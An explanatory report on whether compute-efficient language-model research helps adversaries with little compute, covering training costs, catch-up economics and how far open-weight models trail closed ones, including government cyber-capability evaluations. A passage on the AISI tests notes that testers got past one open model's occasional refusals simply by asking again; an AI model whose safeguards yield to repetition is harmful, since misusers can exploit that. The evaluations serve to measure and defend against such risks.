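# How language-model advances from universities and small companies reach adversaries with little computing power

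## Who builds language models with little computing power, and who might copy them

A large language model is a program that writes text by repeatedly predicting the next fragment. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and a few other companies train the most capable ones in data centers with hundreds of thousands of specialized chips. Universities and small companies also study and build language models, often with a handful of chips per project. A good deal of their research is therefore about getting more out of less computing power ("compute"), and they publish most of that research.

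This openness worries some people who think about security, because criminal gangs, like universities, lack giant data centers. If a university group learns to do with four chips what used to take four hundred, a hostile group with four chips can use the same method. It may even suit the hostile group better than anything from a frontier vendor, meaning a company that trains the most capable models with the most computing power. The general concern is that advances made without frontier-scale computing power are the ones an adversary without it can best use. Whether that is true depends on the kind of use, because "use" covers several jobs whose hardware demands differ by a factor of roughly a million.

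### What it takes to train, adapt and run a model

Pretraining starts with a model whose parameters, the billions of numbers that determine what it writes, are random. The model predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) across a huge body of text, and after each batch an algorithm shifts every parameter slightly in the direction that would have improved the predictions. The remaining error is the loss, which Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, describes as a measure of how well the raw model compresses text. In a second stage, reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks such as science problems and code, and training makes it more likely to repeat whatever scored well.

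A standard approximation for the computation used in pretraining is C ≈ 6ND, where N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training tokens, and C is the total number of floating-point operations (FLOP), the individual additions and multiplications that the chips carry out. For each token, training takes two operations per parameter to make a prediction and four to work out the correction. Fine-tuning, which is further training of an existing model on a smaller set of examples, follows the same formula with a much smaller D. Running a finished model takes only the two prediction operations per parameter for each token. The usual obstacle to running one is memory, since the chips have to hold all the parameters at once.

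*More Computational Resources Do Not Ensure Higher Scholarly Impact* (Chen, Bao and colleagues, 2026) compiles the hardware that authors reported in papers at three leading language-technology conferences. The median for 2025 was 1,248 trillion operations per second at peak, equal to four Nvidia A100 graphics processors (GPUs). The calculation below applies this figure to a university and assumes that the four chips sustain 40% of their peak.

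| Job | Operations | Time on four A100s |
|---|---|---|
| Pretrain a 1-billion-parameter model on 20 billion tokens | 1.2 × 10²⁰ | about 3 days |
| Fine-tune a 7-billion-parameter model on 4 billion tokens | 1.7 × 10²⁰ | about 4 days |
| Pretrain a 7-billion-parameter model on 2 trillion tokens | 8.4 × 10²² | about 5 years |
| Any training run of 10²⁶ operations | 10²⁶ | about 6,300 years |

A small group can't pretrain a large model, but it can alter one that somebody else has pretrained. In the April 2024 survey behind *$100K or 100 Days* (2024), 70–80% of the academic researchers who answered used GPUs for jobs such as fine-tuning models, running them and training small ones, while only 17% reported pretraining models with under a billion parameters.

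Changing someone else's model requires access to it. An open-weight model is one whose trained parameters, or weights, anyone can download, run and change. Miller, Hoffmann and Gelles (2025) point out in *The Use of Open Models in Research* that once a user has downloaded the weights, no outside organization can limit or oversee what happens to them unless the user runs them on someone else's servers. Most open-weight models, including Alibaba's Qwen2.5 family, come without their training code or an adequate account of their training data, so purists don't call them open source.

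Distillation means training one model, the student, on the outputs of a stronger one, the teacher. In the strict sense, the student learns the teacher's probabilities for every possible next token, but most people now use the word for training on the teacher's finished text. The Chinese company DeepSeek used its reasoning model R1 to build a set of about 800,000 examples, some 4 billion tokens, and trained several Qwen2.5 models on it. According to *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), an essay by the research group Epoch AI, the 7-billion-parameter student scored 92.8% on MATH, a set of competition problems, against R1's 97.3%. On GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions, it scored 49.1% against R1's 71.5%. So distillation can pass on a narrow skill with little computing power, but it does much worse with broad knowledge.

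Quantization stores each parameter with fewer bits. A model with 32 billion parameters takes 64 gigabytes at 16 bits each. Rounding each parameter to the nearest of 16 levels reduces it to 4 bits and the model to 16 gigabytes, with some loss of accuracy. The model then fits on an RTX 3090, a desktop graphics card with 24 gigabytes of memory that cost about $1,300 at the time of the 2024 survey.

Anyone can run a quantized, distilled Qwen model of 32 billion parameters at home. But that model's ability came from Alibaba's pretraining and DeepSeek's teacher model, both of which took a lot of computing power. This complicates the claim about small developers, because an adversary with a desktop graphics card may benefit far more from big companies that release their model weights than from any university.

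### Three tiers of developer

Several studies document the gap in computing power between universities and industry. *The De-democratization of AI* (Ahmed and Wahed, 2020) analyzed 171,394 papers from 57 computer science conferences and found that large technology firms and elite universities had increased their presence at the major AI conferences after 2012. It attributed the divergence between large firms and non-elite universities to a "compute divide". *The Compute Divide in Machine Learning* (Besiroglu, Bergerson and colleagues, 2024) found that academic labs built around 65% of the models in the top quarter for compute in the early 2010s, but about 10% in the early 2020s. At the end of 2024, *Expanding Academia's Role in Public Sector AI* (Klyman, Bao and colleagues, 2024) put companies' compute at more than 1,000 times that of universities. Princeton had announced the purchase of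 300 H100s, then Nvidia's best chip, in the same week that Meta announced 350,000.

**Small developers** are university groups and small companies. *Who Gets to Do Computing Research?* (Allen and Taufer, 2026) still relies on the 2024 survey for the typical academic's hardware, which is about four GPUs at a time. In that survey, 85% of respondents had no cloud budget. The survey spread by word of mouth, Twitter and Slack, so its respondents may not be typical, but Chen and colleagues also found that most papers used little hardware. Among the 2025 papers that gave a GPU count, 36% used one or two and only 12% used nine or more. Their sample includes industry papers, which report bigger machines, and about half the 2025 papers didn't give enough detail to count, so the true academic median could well be lower. Research done on small hardware can still be influential. From 2020 to 2023, the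 fifth of papers with the most hardware had 84–90% of the reported GPU capability but only 27–32% of the citations.

Comparable figures for small companies are scarce. The Allen Institute for AI, a nonprofit, is near the top of this tier and perhaps above it. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* compares the institute's OLMo 3.1 Think 32B with xAI's Grok 4, which has nearly 90 times as many parameters, and finds similar results on several benchmarks. Epoch AI notes that the Olmo 3 pipeline included distillation, so some of this efficiency came from a stronger model, and Stanford HAI can't be quite right to credit careful pruning and selection of the training data "alone". The *AI Index* also counts one notable model from academia in 2025 and 87 from industry. Its curators decide which models are notable, and their choices favor record-breaking and much-cited systems, so the count is weak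 evidence of how many modest models universities release.

**Mid-sized developers** include Z.ai, Moonshot, MiniMax and DeepSeek. Z.ai spent $183 million on research compute in the first half of 2025, and MiniMax spent $142 million in the first three quarters, according to stock-market filings compiled by Epoch AI. Anthropic spent about $4.1 billion over the whole year, according to press reports, which are less reliable than filings. Scaled to a full year, Z.ai's spending was roughly a tenth of Anthropic's and MiniMax's a twentieth. Job postings collected by Epoch AI suggest where the chips come from. Moonshot was hiring someone to procure cloud compute, and MiniMax wanted people to help build its own data centers. These companies have little compute only in comparison with frontier developers. Epoch estimates that training DeepSeek-R1 took 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which would take four A100s about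 250 years.

**Frontier vendors** measure their compute in millions of H100-equivalents, the number of H100 chips that would match their mixed hardware. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) gives these median estimates for December 2025: OpenAI 1.74 million, Google DeepMind 1.58 million, Anthropic 1.19 million, Meta's AI lab just under a million and SpaceXAI 615,000. OpenAI's estimate is among the firmer ones because the company disclosed that its data centers drew 1.9 gigawatts, while DeepMind's total could be anywhere from 1 to 2.5 million. OpenAI used about half of its chips to serve customers rather than for research. Spending has climbed since, and Anthropic alone paid nearly $10 billion for compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies*.

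These fleets are a poor guide to the size of any one training run. On December 4, 2026, the Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish disclosed that most Claude models released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, took less than 10²⁶ FLOP, and that much of the recent progress came from better algorithms. The Chinese technology site IT之家 reported this in *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). On the forum LessWrong, backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, took it as bad news for plans to police AI by monitoring large clusters. Another user, Vladimir Nesov, replied that Anthropic's strongest models may still have used more. Either way, the companies that least need compute-saving methods probably have some of the best ones and have not published them.

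### Three kinds of adversary

Criminals and other non-state groups want a tool they can use within weeks and have no reason to pretrain a model. They can run and fine-tune an open-weight model on a desktop GPU or a few rented ones, so the advances that matter to them are quantization, fine-tuning methods that need little computing power, and good small models.

Small states are harder to classify because a small country can own many chips if it chooses to. Klyman and colleagues mention that Switzerland's national supercomputing center offers academics more than 10,000 H100s. At 40% of peak, a machine of that size would perform 10²⁵ operations in a month and 10²⁶ in just under ten months. Switzerland is rich and not considered a rogue state, but its example shows that a lack of chips need not keep a small country's government from training at this scale. The government would also need engineers,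 data and a training recipe that works the first time. Epoch AI has shown that final training runs account for only a small part of what developers spend on research compute. At MiniMax, excluding its Hailuo video models, the share was about 12%. Most of the rest goes to experiments, some of which other developers can skip by reading a good paper.

The third kind is a state or firm that has money and talent but can't buy enough advanced chips. Chinese developers under American export controls are the usual example, though whether a commercial rival counts as an "adversary" depends on who is using the word. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* estimates that Huawei's data center in Inner Mongolia, which runs on the company's own Ascend chips, has about 7% of the capacity of the world's largest. Developers in this position do pretrain large models, so they gain most from distillation and from pretraining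 methods that need less computing power.

Organizations without their own computing infrastructure may still be able to rent it. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that the five largest frontier developers probably used less than half of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. Cloud companies rent out part of the rest.

### Five channels

Diffusion, the spread of a capability from its first developer to others, can happen through papers, code, weights, outputs or people. The channels differ in what the recipient must already have.

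Acting on a paper may be very expensive, even though reading it is free. Even limited information helps. Within seven months, academics who knew only the broad design of AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's protein-structure program, had built a program that came fairly close to it, trained on 64 GPUs for four weeks.

Released code removes much of the guesswork in copying a model, and universities release it more often than companies do. Besiroglu and colleagues checked 94 papers that presented new machine-learning models. About 81% of the all-academic teams released their code, and the researchers estimated by regression that the rate for all-industry teams was about 32 percentage points lower. The sample is small, but the industry result is consistent with Stanford HAI's finding that 80 of 95 notable models in 2025 were released without training code.

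By contrast, none of the eight popular open-weight model families that Miller and colleagues studied came from a university. Seven came from companies (OpenAI, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral and Alibaba) and one from a research institute in the United Arab Emirates. Anyone who downloads the weights gets the finished capability and needs only enough hardware to run the model.

Anyone with an account can obtain a language model's outputs. Anthropic has accused three Chinese developers of distilling Claude, and Epoch estimates that MiniMax's share of the alleged traffic, at least 10 million exchanges, could have yielded 100 billion tokens. People also take unwritten knowledge with them when they change jobs. They move both to and from organizations with more computing power, but mostly to them. Klyman and colleagues cite figures showing that nearly 70% of new AI PhDs were going to industry by 2020.

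Small developers' research reaches others mainly as papers and code, which still leave the recipient with work to do. The model weights and outputs that provide ready-made capability come mostly from richer developers.

### Five links in the claim

For the claim to hold, and for anyone to act on it, five things have to be true.

1. **Advances cut the compute needed.** Epoch adds a condition for rivalry between companies: a trick that helps everyone equally leaves a tenfold gap tenfold. Some inventions, the Transformer design behind today's language models among them, even pay off more at larger scale. That condition matters for a firm trying to catch OpenAI. It matters much less for a criminal, who only needs a model good enough for the job.
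2. **They spread.** The advance has to leave the group that made it, through one of the five channels, and the lag between a frontier model's first showing a capability and an open or small model's matching it has to be short enough to matter.
3. **Adversaries adopt them.** Availability isn't use. A fraudster with a working account on a commercial chatbot may never bother with a fine-tuned model of their own.
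4. **Adoption adds danger.** The measure here is marginal risk, the danger a release adds beyond what existing models and tools already allow. A small model that explains what any search engine would find adds close to none.
5. **Monitoring can notice in time.** This link concerns the remedy, and if it fails the danger is no smaller. A frontier vendor can watch the traffic on its own servers. A quantized model on a desktop card sends no traffic to anyone, so any warning would have to come earlier, from the published research or the release of the weights, or later, from the harm.

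## What economic models predict as training gets cheaper

Methods that save compute also benefit the companies with the biggest data centers, so cheaper training doesn't obviously help actors with little compute more than those with a lot. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) presents a simple model of who gains what.

In Pilz and colleagues' model, an investment of i dollars buys a compute budget of b = f_h(i) operations, where f_h depends on the price of chips. That budget yields performance p = f_a(b), where f_a depends on the algorithms. They call the combined relationship, p = f_a(f_h(i)), compute efficiency. Compute efficiency has improved quickly. Training a program to classify images with 93% accuracy on ImageNet, a standard set of labeled photographs, cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021.

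When performance is plotted against investment as a rising curve, an efficiency gain moves the curve up and to the left. A given level of performance then costs less, so more people can afford it (the access effect). Any given budget also buys more performance than before (the performance effect). These are the same shift measured along different axes, so on a rising curve they always occur together.

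Pilz and colleagues illustrate this with an imaginary "Capability X". A company with a huge budget reaches it first, a firm with a moderate budget reaches it later, and eventually an individual can afford it. By then the first company has already moved on to something better, so it is still ahead even though the capability has spread.

The leader's advantage shrinks if performance hits a ceiling. Classifiers have recognized handwritten digits with over 99% accuracy since the early 2000s, so extra compute barely improves the leader's results and everyone else catches up. Steeply diminishing returns have a similar effect. But a small lead can matter a lot in a zero-sum contest. In algorithmic trading, for example, a marginal speed advantage may be enough to take the profit.

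### How long a small developer waits

Suppose a capability first appears in a model that took 10²⁵ FLOP to train, and a small developer can afford 10²² FLOP. Four A100s would deliver that much in about seven and a half months. The developer is short by a factor of 1,000. If better algorithms cut the required compute by a factor of g every year, the cost after t years is 10²⁵/gᵗ, and it comes within reach when gᵗ = 1,000:

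t = ln(1,000) / ln(g)

If g is sixfold a year, the wait is about 3.9 years, and if it is sixtyfold, the wait is 1.7 years. The wait depends on the logarithm of g, so making g ten times as large cuts the wait by only a bit more than half. Cheaper chips also help a little. If the developer's budget is fixed in dollars and chips improve by a factor of 1.4 a year, the 3.9-year wait falls to 3.2 years.

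The sixfold figure comes from Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*. They combined the results of 179 models on 38 benchmarks into one capability score per model, and assumed that capability equals k × ln(training compute) + b. The slope k measures how much a model gains from extra compute, and b measures the quality of its algorithms and data. They estimated k at 0.168 from three generations of Meta's Llama models, since the models within a generation share a training recipe. Among the most capable models, b rose by 0.297 a year, which raises capability as much as multiplying training compute by e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6.

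The calculation therefore depends on a dozen Llama models. The Llama 3.1 family alone would give an algorithmic improvement of about twentyfold, and the full range is 1 to 50. A factor of 1 means that algorithms don't improve, so the wait never ends.

The sixtyfold figure comes from *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), by Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit concerned with the dangers of advanced AI. Scher picks a score on a benchmark index, finds each model that reached it with less training compute than any model before, and fits a line through them. Repeating this for many scores gives a weighted average reduction in compute of about sixtyfold a year and a median of sixteenfold.

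The catch-up rate is how quickly followers match capabilities that already exist. Followers can train on a stronger model's outputs, and they know the goal is achievable. Ho and colleagues excluded distilled models because they wanted to relate capability to the compute used in a model's own final training run. An adversary has no reason to exclude them, since someone else paid for the stronger model. The catch-up rate is therefore more relevant here, if anyone can measure it properly.

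One critic distrusted Scher's method because its estimates of how fast training compute requirements fall ranged from about twofold to 30,000-fold a year for individual scores. The critic also blamed Grok 3, which many people think needed a lot of compute for what it could do. When an inefficient model is the first to reach a score, the next model to reach it looks like a breakthrough, and Scher acknowledges that a Claude Sonnet model followed Grok 3 about a week later. Removing Grok 3 lowers the most extreme estimate from 30,000-fold to about 3,300-fold, which is still implausible. But rerunning the whole analysis without Grok 3 and the largest Llama 3.1 gave an average of 44-fold and the same median, and the critic withdrew that part of the objection. Other problems remain, because newer models may be better tuned to the benchmarks and reasoning models shift some of the computation from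 training to use. Even so, the two ended up fairly close, with Scher's overall guess at twentyfold and the critic's forecast for one test case implying about thirteenfold.

Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, a review by Anson Ho, gives a best guess of tenfold, with an 80% interval of twofold to fiftyfold. Ho warns that the guess might change from day to day.

| Gain per year | Source of the rate | Wait for a 1,000-fold saving |
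|---|---|---|
| 2× | Low end of Epoch AI's interval | 10 years |
| 6× | Ho and colleagues, central estimate | 3.9 years |
| 10× | Epoch AI, best guess | 3.0 years |
| 16× | MIRI, median | 2.5 years |
| 60× | MIRI, weighted average | 1.7 years |

All of these waits assume that a technique that saves compute at 10²⁵ FLOP saves just as much at 10²². Ho and colleagues make this assumption explicitly and say they lack the data to test it. There are reasons to doubt it. In one experiment that Epoch AI describes, replacing an older network design, the LSTM, with the Transformer cut the compute needed by a factor of 6.3 at 10¹⁵ FLOP and 26 at 3 × 10¹⁶. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (Sanderson, Foley and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes innovations that work at any size from those that need a lot of compute to pay off. Co-author Henry Josephson reports in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?*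 (2025) that three techniques that work at any size together saved a factor of about 3.5 on a model with 165 million parameters. From the literature, the group estimated that innovations that need a lot of compute yield gains of a factor of 10 to 50 or more. This evidence is suggestive at best, because the test model was tiny and the group did not test its classification of techniques at several scales.

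Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, gives a hypothetical example in which the same technique saves a factor of 4 at 10²⁵ FLOP and only 1.1 at 10²⁰. If techniques generally save less at smaller scales, small developers wait longer than the table suggests. If the gain were sixfold at the frontier but threefold at 10²² FLOP, the wait would be 6.3 years. Better training data may shorten the wait. Ho suspects that it accounts for most of the measured progress, and small developers can use it too if someone shares it.

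### When the leader keeps spending more

So far the leader's budget has stayed fixed, which is unrealistic. Pilz and colleagues cite a thirtyfold rise in AI companies' investment between 2013 and 2021. A bigger budget for the leader means that developers with little compute wait longer for the next capability, though not for those that already exist. If the next capability first takes 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, and that requirement falls sixfold a year, a developer limited to 10²² FLOP waits 4.8 years for it.

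This sounds like a race that small developers must lose. Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson (2025), in *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth*, argue that they will nearly catch up anyway, because each extra unit of compute buys less than the one before. They start from an equation for the loss of a well-trained model:

L = 1070 × C^(−0.155) + 1.7

The 1.7 is a floor, since nobody can predict text perfectly. The other term shrinks as compute C grows, but slowly. Two developers begin with $1,000 each, or about 10²⁰ FLOP. Chips improve by a factor of 1.4 a year and algorithms by 2.8, so even the developer who never spends more gets the equivalent of 3.9 times as much compute every year. The leader also raises spending by a factor of 3.57 a year, for a total of 14. The difference between their losses after t years is

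ΔL = 1070 × [(3.9ᵗ × 10²⁰)^(−0.155) − (14ᵗ × 10²⁰)^(−0.155)]

With these numbers, the gap grows to about 0.20 after 3.3 years, then shrinks to 0.09 after ten years and 0.01 after twenty. By year ten the leader is spending about $340 million on a training run against the other's $1,000, but its lead is smaller than in year three. The twenty-year figure isn't a forecast, because the leader would have to spend over $100 trillion on a single run by then. If the leader's spending stalls earlier, the gap closes sooner. The timing is also sensitive to the exponent, and using an older estimate of 0.057 delays the peak to about year ten.

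In the same equations, the small or "meek" developer does much worse when the gap is measured in years rather than loss. After ten years, it has the effective compute that the leader had in about year five, and after twenty years, what the leader had in about year ten. It therefore falls further behind in time while catching up in loss. Whether this counts as convergence depends on how much the remaining difference in loss matters.

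In *Two AI Metrics Diverged*, a follow-up from the same MIT group, Fogelson, Brown and colleagues (2026) prove that the gap must close on any measure with an upper limit, such as a benchmark score that can't exceed 100%. On a measure without a limit, the gap closes only if the measure grows more slowly than the logarithm of the logarithm of compute, subject to some technical conditions. This double logarithm grows extremely slowly, rising from 3.8 to 4.5 as compute goes from 10²⁰ to 10⁴⁰ FLOP. The length of task that a model can complete grows faster than this, so the leader stays ahead on that measure.

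Fogelson and colleagues imagine two software engineers. One checks the code every few hours and only needs it to be correct, so beyond some point a better model doesn't help. The other wants to delegate ever longer jobs and always benefits from a stronger model. Criminals' needs probably differ in the same way. Better models can make a phishing email only so convincing, but each improvement may help with a long intrusion into a well-defended network. Long tasks also favor whoever has the best model, because errors accumulate over many steps and, by the equation above, halving a model's error rate takes roughly 90 times the compute.

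Gundlach and colleagues acknowledge that the data on training budgets are inconclusive. When they use parameter counts as a rough proxy, the gap looks constant or even growing. They also don't know whether their argument still holds with reinforcement learning and synthetic data, which can teach a model things that aren't in human text.

### Inventing, copying and distilling

In an April 2026 essay for Epoch AI, Ho concludes that developers with a tenth of the leader's compute probably can't make up the difference. They can try to do so by inventing better methods, copying the leader's methods, or training on the leader's outputs.

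A poorer lab may try bolder ideas because its resources are scarce, and it loses less on a failed idea when its training runs are small. But testing ideas also takes compute, and rich labs can pay more for talent. Early-career researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic earn about twice as much as those at DeepSeek, after adjusting for the cost of living. Modern Transformer-based language models, scaling laws and reasoning models all came from OpenAI or Google.

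Copying saves a follower some of the research, but even a lab that learned the full recipe on release day would need perhaps three months to train its own version, and the leader would keep advancing in the meantime. Rich labs also copy, since they read academic papers and can inspect open models. Distillation is different because the student model benefits from the teacher's compute and so needs less of its own. Ho guesses that distillation shrinks a tenfold gap by a factor of several but doesn't close it.

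Ho's argument conflicts less with the meek-models argument than their conclusions suggest, because Ho is concerned with who leads, while Gundlach and colleagues are concerned with how much the lead is worth. Gundlach and colleagues already assume that everyone gets the same algorithms. In their equation, a permanent tenfold advantage in compute keeps the reducible part of the leader's loss (everything above the floor) 30% below the rival's, but the absolute gap shrinks as the rival's reducible loss falls.

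Kaplan's statement of December 2026 complicates both positions. According to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026), Kaplan attributes the modest training compute of most 2026 Claude models to rapid algorithmic progress. If leaders can advance without ever larger training runs, the next capability won't need more compute than the last when it first appears. If the compute needed for a given capability falls sixfold a year, a developer with 10²² FLOP would wait about 5.1 years for a 10²⁶-FLOP capability, and no longer than that for its successor.

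Better training methods lower costs for other developers only if those developers learn them. Pilz and colleagues point out that OpenAI published the architecture, data and algorithms of GPT-2 in 2019 but almost nothing about those of GPT-4 in 2023. Others can still learn secret methods through leaks, job changes and independent rediscovery, but the leader could progress much faster than everyone else.

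Kaplan's figures also weaken the case for using loss to measure capability. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had almost the same pretraining loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's internal capability index. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a better pretraining result than its reasoning model o3 but scored 137 to o3's 149. The evaluation setups differed, so small differences may not mean much, but reinforcement learning can evidently produce differences in capability that pretraining loss doesn't reflect.

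Progress also may not be steady. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) found that the pretraining loss of OpenAI's models, measured on the company's own code, had fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 through 2025. Radar Digital notes that capability measures did not speed up to match. Nobody has a settled explanation, so it is rash to assume one value of g for the next four years.

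### Absolute capability or the lead over defenders

These models predict which actors will have which capabilities, and when. How dangerous that is depends on whether an attacker needs a certain level of ability or needs to be better than the defender, which the models mostly leave out.

A lead in model capability may matter more in computer security. Pilz and colleagues suggest that companies with stronger models could find and fix vulnerabilities before attackers with weaker models exploit them. Even when both sides have equally good models, the richer side can run more copies. The delay before attackers get similar models would then give defenders time to prepare, and defenders would benefit if the leader kept pulling ahead, provided the fixes reach the people who need them.

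Defense may be harder in biology. A very capable protein-prediction model might fail to find a cure for a toxic agent that someone designed with a weaker model. If so, the access effect is dangerous by itself, however far ahead the leader is. Convergence makes this worse because it removes whatever advantage the defenders had.

Some dangerous tools may never have needed much compute. The original AlphaFold took about 10²⁰ FLOP, a thousandth of what GPT-3 took in the same year, so the small developer in the example could have trained it a hundred times without waiting. The formula also applies only to people who train their own models. Once a company releases the weights of a model with the capability, anyone who can run the model no longer has to wait.

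## How many months open and small models trail the frontier

People who download models instead of training them must wait for open-weight models to match the best closed models, which developers keep on their own servers. Researchers measure this lag as the time between an open-weight model's release and the release of the earliest closed model that scored at least as high on the same benchmark.

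Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured the lag in days using an index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis. Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on November 4, 2026. The model scored 337, which Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 64 days earlier. By December 3 no open-weight model had scored higher, so the lag had grown to 93 days. Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, was 177 days behind. On their release days, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B had trailed by 71 days, DeepSeek-R1 by 130 and Kimi K3 by 95.

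Release-day figures show the lag at its shortest, because it grows by a day every day until a better open model comes out. All these figures also cover only scores that open models have already reached. The best closed model on December 3, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368. Knowing how long open models will take to reach that score would be much more useful to someone defending a network, but nobody will know until one does.

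### General ability

Epoch AI tracks the gap on its Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into one score. In October 2025, it compared the best closed and open models released since January 2023 and found that open models were 3.5 months behind on average (90% confidence interval 1.1 to 5.3 months), with a headline figure of three months. There was no gap for part of 2024, because Llama 3.1 405B scored level with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but the gap reopened when OpenAI released o1-mini. Raschka puts the same Llama model 71 days behind.

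Part of the disagreement comes from the rule for a tie. Epoch AI counts an open model as having caught up if the difference in scores isn't statistically significant. For its next estimate, covering January 1 to May 28, 2026, Epoch resampled the benchmark scores many times, recalculated the index each time, and counted an open model as caught up if it beat the closed one in at least 5% of the resamples. This rule is generous, since a model can pass even if it is probably a little worse. The average lag was four months, or 8 index points, which is about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. The lag would be six months if the open model's central estimate had to be higher than the closed model's. The choice of rule therefore affects the estimate more than the change from 2025 to 2026 does, and the two Epoch figures are poor evidence that the gap has widened.

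Comparing models by task length gives a similar figure. The evaluation group METR estimates the longest task, measured by how long it takes a human, that a model has a 50% chance of completing. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) reports a fit to METR's data that puts open models about 4.4 months behind closed ones. At the closed models' rate of progress, that gap means they can handle tasks about 1.74 times as long as open models can.

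### Cyber tasks

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tracks how far open models trail the frontier in hacking ability because that lag is the time defenders have to prepare. In July 2026, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put the lag at four to seven months, compared with six to ten months for open models released between January and September 2025. The earlier figure comes from internal evaluations that AISI has summarized but not published in full.

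AISI tested Z.ai's GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek's V4-Pro on 70 narrow tasks, such as finding vulnerabilities, attacking websites and breaking cryptography. GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, which were four months older. V4-Pro matched Claude Opus 4.5, which was five months older. GLM-5.2's result held at all four levels of difficulty. A technical person with little security experience could usually solve 18 of the tasks, 25 suited someone with one to three years in the field, 19 needed three to ten years and 8 needed more than ten. Each model got five attempts per task, with up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt.

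The models did worse on a long attack. AISI's "The Last Ones" simulates a corporate network of about 20 machines, where an intruder has to complete 32 steps in sequence, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. Each model made ten runs of up to 100 million tokens. GLM-5.2 kept pace with Opus 4.6 as far as step 11, then stalled, and overall got about as far as Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older. V4-Pro fell short of Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and wasn't at the frontier even when it came out.

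AISI treats this result as weaker evidence because it has far fewer simulated networks than narrow tasks. AISI also can't tell whether a model stalls because it lacks the skill to get past the next obstacle or because it can't keep to a long plan. The network had no active defenders, and the models faced no penalty for setting off alerts, so a model that succeeded there might still fail against a well-defended company. On the other hand, AISI made no special effort to maximize the open models' performance and thinks it slightly underestimated them. Their safeguards barely hindered the tests. V4-Pro occasionally refused a task, mostly in reverse engineering, and AISI got around this by asking again.

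The open models were much cheaper to run. At the developers' advertised prices, a 100-million-token run on a simulated network cost about $85 with either Opus model, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4-Pro. On tasks that both models always solved, Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 per task compared with $6.12 for GLM-5.2, and Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 compared with $0.28 for V4-Pro. AISI used other hosting companies for the open models, so it may have paid different amounts. An attacker could make about 70 runs with V4-Pro for the price of one Opus run. The extra runs would help if V4-Pro fails at random, but not if it gets stuck at the same step every time.

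Another estimate of the cyber gap is close to AISI's. The Decoder, a technology news site, reports that the research group Lyptus put open models 5.7 months behind on 291 tasks. CAISI, the US government's AI testing center, gave no figure in months. It judged that GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open model for cyber work at its release, but still well below the strongest closed American models.

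*Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Barry, Epoch AI, October 2026) found that Z.ai's GLM-5.3 scored as well on a cyber version of the ECI as the best closed models had six to seven months earlier. Epoch AI says this version combines about fifteen benchmarks, most of which test whether a model can build an exploit, the code that takes advantage of a weakness. Epoch's estimate may differ from AISI's partly because the two count from different dates. *The Epoch Brief* (Mantell and Stewart, 2026) compares GLM-5.3 with the top closed models "from 6-7 months ago", which suggests that Epoch counts back from October, whereas AISI counts from release to release. GLM-5.3 came out in August, according to a timeline in *Open Language Models* (Lambert, 2026), so AISI's method would lower Epoch's figure by about two months, to near the bottom of AISI's range.

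A steady lag doesn't indicate how dangerous the newest open model is. In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview scored about seven months ahead of trend on Epoch's cyber index. AISI warned in July that it couldn't predict from its results whether open models would repeat that jump, but they largely have. In December, AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) compared the two models on three new simulated networks with stronger security. Kimi's weights came out roughly five months after Mythos 5, which dates from June. Neither model completed the hardest network. AISI concluded that the gap had "broadly held" while openly available models had become more capable.

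### Why the figures differ

Estimates of the lag differ most between public and private benchmarks. A 2026 analysis covered nine public benchmarks and eight private ones, with at least some questions kept secret. For each benchmark, it set thresholds, usually every five percentage points, and measured how long open models took to cross each one after a closed model had. For example, OpenAI's o1-preview crossed several thresholds in September 2024, and DeepSeek-R1 crossed the same ones about 4.3 months later. Based on about 110 crossings, the analysis put the current lag at four to six months on public benchmarks and eight to ten on private ones. On both kinds, the lag was smallest around R1's release in January 2025 and has grown since.

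| Source | Date | Test | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Oct. 2025 | General index, 2023–2025 | 3.5 |
| Epoch AI | May 2026 | General index, 2026 | 4 (6 on a stricter rule) |
| Mozilla | Sept. 2026 | Length of task | 4.4 |
| Raschka | Dec. 2026 | General index, best open model | 3 |
| AISI | July 2026 | 70 narrow cyber tasks | 4–5 |
| AISI | July 2026 | Simulated networks, GLM-5.2 | Just under 7 |
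| Lyptus, via The Decoder | 2026 | 291 cyber tasks | 5.7 |
| Barry | Oct. 2026 | About 15 cyber benchmarks | 6–7 |
| Analysis of 17 benchmarks | 2026 | Public benchmarks | 4–6 |
| Analysis of 17 benchmarks | 2026 | Private benchmarks | 8–10 |

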